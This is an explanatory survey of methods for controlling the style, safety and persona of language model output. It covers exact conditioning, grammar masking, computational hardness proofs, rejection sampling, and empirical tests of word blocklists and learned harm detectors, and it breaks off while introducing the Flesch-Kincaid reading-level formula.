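# Controlling the style, safety and persona of language model outputs

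## What semantic attributes are and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a vast collection of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots, writing assistants and customer-service agents run on such models. Companies that build these products care about how the output is written as well as its content. A bank may want formal replies, a tutoring service may want patient ones, and almost every developer wants to keep out abuse and dangerous instructions. Researchers call the work of meeting such requirements controllable text generation. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as guiding a model towards predefined conditions, such as safety, sentiment or a literary style, while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied.

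Semantic attributes are properties of a text that depend on its overall meaning or effect, such as politeness, harmfulness and the character that seems to be speaking. Two texts can state the same facts but differ in such an attribute. For example, *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) presents the same notice for a campus sustainability day at several levels of enthusiasm. The opening sentence ends in a full stop in the plain version and an exclamation mark at the next level, while the date and the workshops stay the same.

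### How a model writes

A model reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary; GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind much of the early research, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

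p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the upright bar means "given". *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the draw with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model assigns Canberra the highest probability but gives some to other cities, such as Melbourne and Sydney, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Control, in the broad sense of any method that makes an attribute more or less likely in the output, works on these probabilities in some way.

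A language model generates text from left to right and doesn't revise earlier tokens. Gârbacea and Mei (2022) explain in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* that this order makes it hard to impose requirements at arbitrary positions in the output. An attribute of the whole text is even harder to impose, because most of the text doesn't exist yet when the model starts.

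Current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. The weights are the strengths of the connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Activations are the numbers that the units produce while the model processes a text. They change with every token, while the weights normally stay fixed when the model is in use.

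Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives it broad abilities. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, for instance by using dialogues in a desired style or rewarding outputs that people prefer. A prompt is the input the model receives. A system prompt is the part of that input the developer writes, which comes before the user's messages and gives standing instructions, such as to answer as a courteous librarian would.

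### Rule-based constraints and semantic attributes

A rule-based constraint is a requirement about symbols, such as a banned word, a grammar or a maximum length, and a program can check it exactly. Checking a semantic attribute requires judging the whole text.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a rule about exact words and a semantic attribute. The rule forbids a vulgar three-word phrase that begins with "full of". A program can enforce it during generation by setting the probability of the swear word to zero whenever the last two tokens are "full" and "of". The semantic example is the sentence "he's got some attitude!", whose snarky tone doesn't come from any single word. A ban on "attitude" would block a nurse's note about a patient's positive attitude and would miss snarky sentences that don't use the word. The tone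 also depends on context, since a coach might say the same sentence about a young player with admiration.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses the term "prefix-checkable" for requirements that a program can test on an unfinished text. A poetry generator can guarantee metre and rhyme by never choosing a word that breaks the pattern. It cannot guarantee formality or topic this way, because a neutral opening can lead to a formal sentence or a chatty one.

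The two kinds of requirement also need different tests. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model to follow both. For keywords and length they counted only exact matches, while for topic, sentiment and style they trained a classifier to score the output. The two kinds are not perfectly distinct, however. They also requested sentences with a given grammatical structure, which looks like a rule, but they checked the structure with a parser, and an English parser is itself a trained model that makes mistakes. Liang and colleagues call the two kinds "hard" and "soft" control, while Ahmed and colleagues call them syntactic and semantic constraints.

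A verifier is a function that reads a whole text and returns the probability that it has a given attribute. Most verifiers are classifiers trained on labelled examples. A model judge is similar, but it is a language model that rates another model's output against a written description. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), the judge receives a question, a reply and a short definition of impoliteness that covers disrespect, condescension and harsh phrasing, and returns a score from 0 to 100. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of instruction following in many languages, uses a coarser scale for sarcasm. A reply gets 1 for irony or mockery, 0.7 if it feels sarcastic overall but perhaps not obviously, and 0 if it shows no sign of irony or mockery. For example, "He's got some attitude!" might well get 0.7 without context. Experiments are needed to determine how closely such scores match the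 judgement of human readers.

A verifier makes it possible to define perfect control. The exact conditional distribution is the model's own distribution over texts, restricted to those with the attribute and rescaled to sum to one. Where the verifier returns a probability instead of a yes or no, each text counts in proportion to its score:

p(x | a) = p(x) φₐ(x) / Σ p(x′) φₐ(x′)

In this formula a is the attribute, φₐ(x) is the verifier's score for text x, and the sum runs over every possible text x′. Suppose a model could give only three replies, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a politeness verifier scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, which add up to 0.30, so the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The rude reply falls from most likely to least likely. The middling reply is still more likely than the most polite one because its original probability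 was three times as high. Perfect control therefore keeps as much of the model's own preferences as the attribute allows. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 20-token continuation can take about 10⁹⁴ forms, which is too many to list, so practical methods approximate the sum.

### Formality, safety and warmth

Formality is an attribute of style, toxicity and appropriate refusal are attributes of safety, and warmth is an attribute of persona. Persona is the stable character, manner and values that a model's outputs seem to express. For measurement, these attributes differ in who decides whether they are present.

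Convention determines what counts as formal. Competent readers of a language mostly know that "prefer" is more formal than "want", and a researcher can collect their judgements in a labelled corpus. Zhou and colleagues took their formality examples from one such corpus, Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus. The people who built the corpus in effect decide what counts as formal for every classifier that learns from it.

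Whether a text counts as toxic is usually decided by a vote among annotators. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used public comments that had each been labeled by several annotators. It counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and as nontoxic only if none did. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million nontoxic ones. Comments that some annotators, but fewer than half, called toxic were in neither group, so the training examples left out many of the cases on which people disagree.

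Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the request as much as on the reply. For example, "I can't help with that" is a good answer to a request for help building a bomb, but not to one for help boiling an egg. Someone therefore has to write a policy on which requests the model should help with. For a commercial product, this is primarily the developer's responsibility, within the law. A verifier that only detects refusals cannot determine whether they are appropriate. The impoliteness judge described above, for instance, returns "REFUSAL" when a model clearly declines to answer, whatever the reason.

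The person in the conversation has the strongest claim to decide whether a reply is warm, because a reply that an outside rater calls friendly may seem glib to a grieving user. Researchers can supply words for describing warmth. *Handle with CARE* (2026), a study of how online communities react, lists "welcoming" and "friendly" tones under social warmth and openness, separate from empathy and compassion. Persona also has to hold over many replies, so a single text is weak evidence for it.

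Even careful judges can disagree about a simple attribute. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the most positive of four continuations of a story. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. Part of the disagreement arose because the four texts were often similar, but a verifier trained on such choices still learns the labellers' tastes along with the attribute.

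### Where control can act

A developer can step in at five places between the training of a model and the moment a user reads its output.

| Place | What the developer does | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | Blocks texts that a verifier scores badly, or generates N complete texts and keeps the one with the best score (best-of-N) | A verifier and the finished texts |
| Text during generation | Scores candidate tokens or partial texts and shifts the probabilities towards the attribute | Access to next-token probabilities |
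| Written instructions | Describes the desired manner in a prompt or system prompt, sometimes with examples | Access to the input |
| Activations | Adds a steering vector, a list of numbers scaled by a chosen strength, at some layer while the model runs | Access to the model's internals |
| Weights | Fine-tunes the model on examples or rewards | Training data, computing power and a way to change the weights |

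Yang and Klein give an example of scoring during generation. A sentence has two tokens so far, and the candidates for the third include "want" and "prefer". For each candidate, a classifier estimates the chance that the completed sentence will be formal. Their method multiplies that estimate by the language model's probability for the candidate, rescales the products to sum to one and draws the next token, in this case "prefer".

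Instructions and activation steering both act inside the model. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that the influence of a prompt's tokens spreads through the layers to later positions in the text. Activation steering instead changes the internal representations directly. According to *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), most steering methods compute the steering vector from the difference in activations between examples with and without the target concept.

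Convenience is a major reason developers choose prompting. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls it the dominant approach. The paper describes fine-tuning as impractical for products that must change persona while running, such as educational tutors, and activation steering as hard for practitioners to adopt. A developer who uses a model through a company's interface may have no access to its activations.

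### Measuring what control does to the rest of the text

Efficacy is how strongly a method produces the attribute it aims at. A side effect is an unintended change in another attribute or ability, such as a loss of factual accuracy in a model made warmer. Two general measures of disturbance appear throughout the literature.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q it is

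KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each text is under P than under Q. It is zero when the two are identical. If a model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and control changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51, so the order matters. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to earn a high score for positive sentiment and subtracted a penalty that grew with its KL divergence from the original model, because training on the score alone would have led to incoherent text.

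Perplexity measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text, and researchers use it as a rough gauge of fluency. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain at each token as a choice among 25 equally likely options. Liu and colleagues measured 25.45 for ordinary GPT-2 output and 32.41 after their method had reduced its toxicity, which suggests a modest loss of fluency. However, high perplexity does not always mean bad writing. In Yang and Klein's test on the final couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets, the original couplets had an average perplexity of 333.8, against 44.3 for GPT-2's attempts, because the reference model assigned higher probabilities to modern English.

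### Origins, 2019 to 2021

The field took much of its present shape between 2019 and 2021. The systems of those years are now outdated, and most ran on versions of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion weights. In September 2019 Keskar and colleagues released CTRL, a model trained on texts that each began with a label, or control code. Given the opening words "A knife", it wrote a horror scene with the code for horror and a favourable review with the code for reviews. In the same month Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for style with as few as 5,000 human comparisons. That December, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the weights unchanged and used a small classifier to push the activations towards an attribute at each token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small model with control codes to guide a larger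 one, which was more than 30 times faster than the plug-and-play method. In 2021 Yang and Klein trained classifiers to predict an attribute of the finished text from its opening. The same year Liu and colleagues introduced DExperts, which adjusts a model's probabilities using an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. The scores reported in these papers should be treated with some caution. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran twelve systems, including CTRL, GeDi and DExperts, on shared tests of sentiment, topic and keyword control. The results differed substantially from the original ones and were in most cases worse.

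## What has been proved about rules and exact control

Researchers can judge any method of control by how closely it matches the exact conditional distribution. Several papers have proved partial results about whether a program can reach that distribution. A program can guarantee many rules about symbols with little computation, but matching the exact conditional distribution is much harder, even for simple rules. Semantic attributes add a further difficulty because nobody knows how to write them as rules.

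### The target, one token at a time

The exact conditional distribution p(x | a) gives each text x a probability proportional to p(x) φₐ(x), its original probability times the verifier's score. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to aim for this distribution when the verifier answers only yes or no. It has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of all the distributions that produce only texts with the attribute, and it preserves the ratios between those texts' probabilities. For example, suppose a model gives a polite sentence that places the first potato farming in South America 100 times the probability of a polite one that places it in Africa. Exact control of politeness would keep that ratio, along with the model's other preferences among polite texts.

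A model that writes one token at a time needs a version of the formula for each step. Ahmed and colleagues derive the probability of a next token v after an unfinished text s:

p(v | s, a) = p(v | s) × F(sv) / F(s)

Here sv is the unfinished text s with the token v added. F is the average verifier score of the finished text over all the ways the model could continue, weighted by their probabilities. With a yes-or-no verifier, F is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. The model already computes p(v | s), but F is hard to compute because it requires a forecast for every candidate token.

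### How a mask enforces a rule

Programs can enforce many rules without any such forecast. A formal grammar is a set of rules defining which strings are valid, for instance as commands in a programming language. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and uses its state to track its progress through the string. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that parsing algorithms build an automaton that masks every token that provably leads outside the grammar. Masking a token means setting its probability to zero and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to one.

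*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for operations on bits. After "(bv", only the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor fit, so the software allows "a", "l" or "o" as the next token and masks "x". It keeps only tokens that can still lead to a valid ending, so every finished string is valid.

Output that follows a rule can still have the wrong probabilities. For example, a model writes two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second is "bad" or "good", and the probability of "bad" is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. A rule forbids "bad".

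| Text | Original model | Masking "bad" | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A good | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B bad | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B good | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Masking doesn't affect the first token, because both A and B can still lead to "good". It then forces "good" in either case, so each valid text gets probability 0.5. Exact conditioning uses the forecast F, which is 0.1 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.5 at the start. The probability of A becomes 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for B. Unlike masking, exact conditioning preserves the original model's nine-to-one ratio of "B good" to "A good".

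Kim and colleagues describe the same effect with a ban on the word "malaria". A sentence that begins by saying mosquitoes raise the risk of something often leads to that word. Such openings become rarer under the exact conditional distribution, but with a mask the model writes them as often as before and then has to finish with another word.

The distortion can be large when one choice leaves far fewer valid endings than another. In an example that Özgü and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a model writes five random bits under a rule that allows only 00000 and strings starting with 1. Exact conditioning gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first bit is 0 half the time and the rule then forces the rest to be 0.

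Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, proved that masking is exact at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. They measured the error as total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no texts in common, and is 0.4 in the two-token example. For Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small sets of valid strings in JSON, a common data format, and reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets. All of these outputs obeyed the grammar. A developer who only needs a file that another program can read may not mind the distortion, but it matters if some valid answers are better than others.

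### Why exact conditioning is hard even for simple rules

Ahmed and colleagues call syntactic constraints "easy" because a program can compile each one into a compact graph that represents all the valid texts. However, *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that exact conditioning can be intractable even when the rule only fixes the length of the text. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a language model.

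The puzzle is called satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula about true-or-false variables, the task is to find out whether any assignment of values makes it true. A computer can check one assignment quickly, but the number of assignments doubles with each extra variable, and no known method is fast on every formula. Here is a small one:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

Five of its eight assignments make it true. For example, it is true if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false.

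Pachet and Roy's construction gives a language model for any such formula. For this one, the model writes three random bits, one per variable, with 1 for true. If the bits satisfy the formula, the text ends at the fourth token. If not, the model adds one of two filler tokens at random and the text ends at the fifth. Each next-token probability is easy to compute because it takes at most one check of the formula. Each of the five satisfying texts has a probability of 1/8, and every other text has 1/16. Anyone who could always find the most probable text could therefore solve SAT by checking whether that text ends at the fourth token. This makes exact decoding, the search for the single most probable text, NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

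Conditioning on length is even harder. The total probability of texts that are exactly four tokens long is 5/8, the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. A program that could compute this total for every formula could therefore count the solutions of every SAT puzzle. Computer scientists call problems at least as hard as this counting #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). Even checking whether the total is above zero would determine whether the formula has a solution. Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines of verse with a fixed number of syllables and to filling a gap before a fixed ending.

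A rule can be easy to enforce but hard to condition on. A program can enforce a rule by checking only whether a valid ending exists, but to sample from the exact conditional distribution it needs the total probability of all valid endings, and in general it has no short way to add them up. The grammar itself can also make this difficult. Nie and colleagues proved that computing the chance of a valid ending is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets. This is true even if the model picks each token independently of the earlier ones.

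Some special cases are tractable. In a Markov model, the next token depends only on a bounded summary of the past, so a program can combine the model with the rule's automaton and add up the probabilities of all endings step by step. A requirement about the opening words is easy for any model, because the software can start from those words.

### What richer logical rules add

An ordinary grammar can't express rules that depend on the situation. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) uses Answer Set Grammars, which add logical conditions and facts about the task to a grammar. One of its tests is Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking coloured blocks. An ordinary grammar can ensure that "pickup red" is a well-formed command, and an Answer Set Grammar can also forbid the command when the hand already holds a block. At each step, the software keeps every partial parse of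 the text so far and allows only tokens that extend at least one of these parses without breaking a condition.

Enforcing the logical conditions guarantees that the finished plan obeys the rules, but not that it reaches the goal, since a plan that picks up a block and puts it down again also obeys them. In a test on 50 problems, a small Llama model with one billion weights solved none unaided and 6% with the logical conditions alone. It solved 76% when the software also searched among valid plans for one that reached the goal. Search without the logical conditions solved only 12%, so the gain required both. The search needs a measure of the distance to the goal.

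To use the method, someone has to write the conditions in a logic programming language, although Albinhassan and colleagues suggest that language models could help. The time needed to check the conditions grows exponentially in the worst case, and it averaged 123 seconds per output on a set of artificial grammars. Each output must also be simply valid or invalid, which they say rules out tasks such as summarization. When the software samples text, it uses a mask, which can distort probabilities as in the two-token example.

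Other systems extend the idea to computer programs. *AGDecode* (2026) uses a logic solver to reject any token that would leave no valid completion. *ChopChop* (2025) applies constraints to a program's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. In both papers, "semantic" constraints are limited to properties that a programmer can define exactly, and programmers have no such definition of condescension.

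### Why a neural verifier does not provide a mask

Ahmed and colleagues state that converting a classifier, such as one that scores politeness, into an automaton is NP-hard even when the classifier is a single neuron. This conversion is called compilation. They cite *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020), which credits the result to earlier work by Shih, Choi and Darwiche.

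These neurons add up weighted yes-or-no inputs and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold. For example, a neuron with three inputs weighted 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52 is equivalent to a short rule. It outputs 1 if both positively weighted inputs are on, or if just one of them is on and the negatively weighted input is off. For larger neurons, the equivalent rule can be enormous. The general bound for n inputs is a diagram of about 2^(n/2) yes-or-no tests, or roughly 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs.

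Compiling a verifier may still be feasible despite the NP-hardness result. Shi and colleagues also show that when a neuron's weights and threshold are whole numbers, its diagram grows only in proportion to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. For 100 inputs with weights of at most 1,000, that is on the order of ten million tests. They used this method to compile small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Text verifiers are far larger, though, and joining the diagrams of many neurons can still produce an intractable circuit. An automaton can also update its state when a text grows by one token, but Ahmed and colleagues know of no efficient way to update a neural verifier's score without processing the whole text again.

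Even a compiled verifier would make a poor mask. A mask removes a token only when no acceptable ending remains, and almost any opening can still lead to one. For example, "He's got some attitude" could continue with "and the whole team loves him for it". The mask would therefore allow nearly every token until the text was almost finished, and it would never remove any if the verifier gave every text a score above zero. Controlling a semantic attribute depends on how likely a good ending is, and estimating that again requires the forecast F.

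Filtering by meaning also has limits that apply to any filter, however it works. The harm in a text can depend on what its reader already knows, so several harmless answers may add up to dangerous instructions. No filter can efficiently read a well-encrypted message without the key. If the text is a computer program, no general procedure can determine in every case what it will do. We can't estimate from these limits how often a filter fails on ordinary text.

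### What training alone cannot achieve

Fine-tuning can make a token very unlikely but never impossible. In its last step, a language model converts each token's score into a probability with the softmax function. This function raises the number e to the power of the score and divides the result by the sum of these values for all tokens, so the probability is always above zero. Kim and colleagues consider a model trained on texts that never contain the word "bad". The word becomes rarer, but the model can still write any text it could write before. They note that the same limit applies to the standard methods of training on human preferences.

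Small probabilities matter in a widely used product. If a forbidden word had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each token, about one in 2,000 replies of 500 tokens would contain it. The software that generates text can discard the least likely tokens, but the guarantee then comes from that software rather than from training.

The first theorem of Kim and colleagues shows that, if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient language model and an efficient yes-or-no verifier for which no efficient model that writes from left to right produces the exact conditional distribution. P ≠ NP means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, and most computer scientists believe it. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, as it does in all the standard designs of language model.

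The proof relies on SAT. The original model writes a formula followed by an assignment, which may be right or wrong, and the verifier accepts the text if the assignment satisfies the formula. The exact conditional distribution therefore contains only solvable formulas followed by correct solutions. A left-to-right model that matched it would give the formula alone a positive probability exactly when the formula had a solution. One could then solve SAT quickly, contradicting the assumption, by running the model over any formula, multiplying the token probabilities and checking whether the result was zero. Verification is easy because the assignment is already written, but the model has to generate the formula before it writes any assignment.

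### Generating texts and discarding failures

Rejection sampling samples from the exact conditional distribution. The software generates a complete text with the original model, applies the verifier, and starts again if the verifier rejects it. If the verifier returns a probability instead of a yes or no, the software keeps the text with that probability. In the two-token example, the software keeps half of the texts, and one in ten of those is "A good", which is the correct proportion.

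The number of attempts needed depends on the acceptance rate, the share of texts that are kept. An acceptance rate of 30% requires 3.3 attempts on average, and a rate of 0.01% requires 10,000. The user also cannot see any of the text until it is finished.

Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts with a method called GUARD. It first trains a model to approximate the exact conditional distribution and then discards that model's failures. Their second theorem describes the trade-off. Let g be the exact conditional distribution, q the trained model and g′ the distribution of the texts that survive. Then

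KL(g ‖ q) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log(acceptance rate)

KL(g ‖ q) measures how far the trained model is from the target, and KL(g ‖ g′) measures the distortion that remains in the output. The other term, −log(acceptance rate), is zero if every text passes and grows as more of them fail, so it measures how much extra sampling is needed. Neither KL(g ‖ g′) nor −log(acceptance rate) can exceed KL(g ‖ q), so better training limits both.

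The two-token example shows the extremes. If q is the original model, the texts that pass have exactly the right distribution, but the acceptance rate is only 0.5, and its negative natural logarithm is 0.69. If q is the masked model, every text passes and that logarithm is zero, but the distortion is 0.37. GUARD is designed to keep both numbers low, and in one experiment it raised the acceptance rate almost 180-fold with little distortion.

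GUARD guarantees that its outputs pass the verifier, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can still be undesirable if the verifier makes mistakes. For example, a politeness classifier that misses sarcasm would let sarcastic replies through even if the sampling were exact.

### How far the proofs reach

These hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case. Pachet and Roy, and Kim and colleagues, built models to encode logic puzzles and proved that no efficient method works for every such model, so a particular chatbot may still not be hard to condition on politeness.

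A program can often estimate the forecast F well. It can generate some continuations, score them with the verifier and take the average. If the true value is 0.3, an estimate from 1,000 continuations is typically off by about 0.015. Nie and colleagues proved how such errors affect the choice of the next token under a grammar. If no forecast is off by more than δ, and the forecasts for the allowed tokens average m, the total variation error at that step is at most

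δ / (m − δ)

With m = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.11. With m = 0.06 and the same δ, the bound is 5, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1. Attributes that are common in a model's output are therefore much easier to control accurately than rare ones, although small errors can add up over a long text. The same algebra applies to the average score of a neural verifier.

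Researchers have found good approximations for rules. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 completions per grammar to predict whether a partial text would end up valid. Averaged over their grammars, the KL divergence from the exact distribution was four to five times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 25% longer. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) builds on Ctrl-G, which approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, whose bounded state lets a program compute its forecasts exactly. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes methods that approach the exact distribution through repeated sampling. For neural verifiers, Ahmed and colleagues estimate the forecast from a sample text and the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the text would change the verifier's score.

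No approximation is good in every case, however. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that some next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate. Pachet and Roy's construction leads to a similar conclusion, because an estimate of the total probability that was always right to within a factor of two would distinguish zero from any positive number, and so would solve SAT. The hard instances are those in which acceptable texts are extremely rare or don't exist. Requiring a friendly tone is not such a case, since many of a chatbot's ordinary replies are already friendly.

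## Tests of word lists and text formulas

A program can enforce a ban on a word without exception, but the developer usually wants to prevent something that the word is only a sign of, such as abuse. Researchers have measured how well banned words identify the unwanted content, mostly for toxicity, because large collections of labelled comments exist for it.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can miss a text that has the attribute (a false negative) or flag a text that lacks it (a false positive). Suppose a word list screens 1,000 comments, 100 of which readers consider toxic.

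| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 60 (false negatives) |
| Not toxic | 20 (false positives) | 880 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the filter flags, here 40%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 67%. The filter classifies 92% of the comments correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would classify 90% correctly, so accuracy means little when the attribute is rare. Many papers instead report the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is 0.5 here and would be 1 for a perfect filter.

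Adding words to the list never lowers recall, but it tends to lower precision because many words, like "attitude", also have harmless uses.

### A word filter on GPT-2

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) includes an early test of a word filter on a language model's output. The researchers split 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had GPT-2 write 25 short continuations of each first half. Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. The word filter prevented GPT-2 from generating any word on a public list of profanity and slurs.

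The filter made little difference. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of nontoxic prompts without the filter and 43% with it. For toxic prompts, the figure fell from 88% to 81%. Further training on nontoxic web pages worked much better, reducing the figures to 23% for nontoxic prompts and 59% for toxic ones.

As with the ban on "malaria", the model begins such sentences as often as before and finishes them in other words. The filter's true benefit may be even smaller than measured. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers rely too much on swearwords, so Perspective may have given low scores to insults that contained none.

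### The blocklist behind C4

The same list was also used to filter the training data of later models. Google researchers built C4, a collection of web text, and used it to train T5, one of the largest language models of its time. They deleted every page that contained any word from the list, which other people had compiled to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what this step removed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

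The blocklist cut the number of documents in the collection by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Much of the deleted text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. These figures do not give an exact error rate, because a page about politics can also be hateful.

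The losses fell unevenly. A statistical model assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled, and the blocklist had removed these shares:

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The statistical model learned the varieties from word use in 60 million tweets. It may have treated some words on the blocklist as evidence of a variety, which would exaggerate the gap. The blocklist was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed documents, the researchers classed 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build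 such collections, because they expected the resulting models to work poorly on text by and about the groups whose writing was missing.

### Hateful text without slurs

Implicit hate conveys contempt for a group through stereotypes or insinuation, and it doesn't need a slur. Researchers have collected examples in the Implicit Hate Corpus, which contains real posts, and ToxiGen, which contains synthetic ones. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used both to test AutoMod, the moderation tool of the live-streaming site Twitch. They sent more than 107,000 comments to private channels with the relevant filters at their strictest setting.

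AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 6.8% of those from the two collections of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages, it removed all of the messages. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or to express pride.

Twitch describes AutoMod as based on machine learning, so it isn't simply a word list, but it made both of the errors expected of one. Removing the messages with added slurs was correct, because adding a slur makes a message more hateful. The problem was that AutoMod caught so few hateful messages without slurs.

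### Keyword filters compared with learned detectors

The simplest word-based detector counts every word on a list equally. A program can instead learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests this approach on XSTest, a set of prompts in which both the safe and the unsafe examples contain alarming words. The paper measures AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

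A classifier that used single words scored 0.679, and the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations, scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on four models. The activations evidently contained information about a request's danger that the text-only classifiers could not extract from its words.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by other people. The text classifier scored 0.640 there, and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Using activations reduced the dependence on alarming words but did not remove it.

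Probes need labelled examples, which a developer may not have. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a method that doesn't need them, as part of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. The method uses individual neurons in openly available models. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a type of harmful text, based on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and what the neuron contributed to the model's output.

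The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, which looks for texts that resemble a given description or example. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Although this order did not hold in every case, it suggests that developers without labelled data can often improve on a keyword list if they have access to the model's activations. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to steer what a model writes.

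Detectors that process the whole message can still have poor precision. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) tested two language models, Llama and DeepSeek, on chats from two Twitch channels. The models found 81% to 90% of the toxic messages, but only 25% to 37% of the messages they flagged were toxic. The paper attributes the false alarms to the models' lack of information about each community's habits. A word list would also lack this information.

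### Reading level as a formula

Style has its own symbolic stand-ins. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

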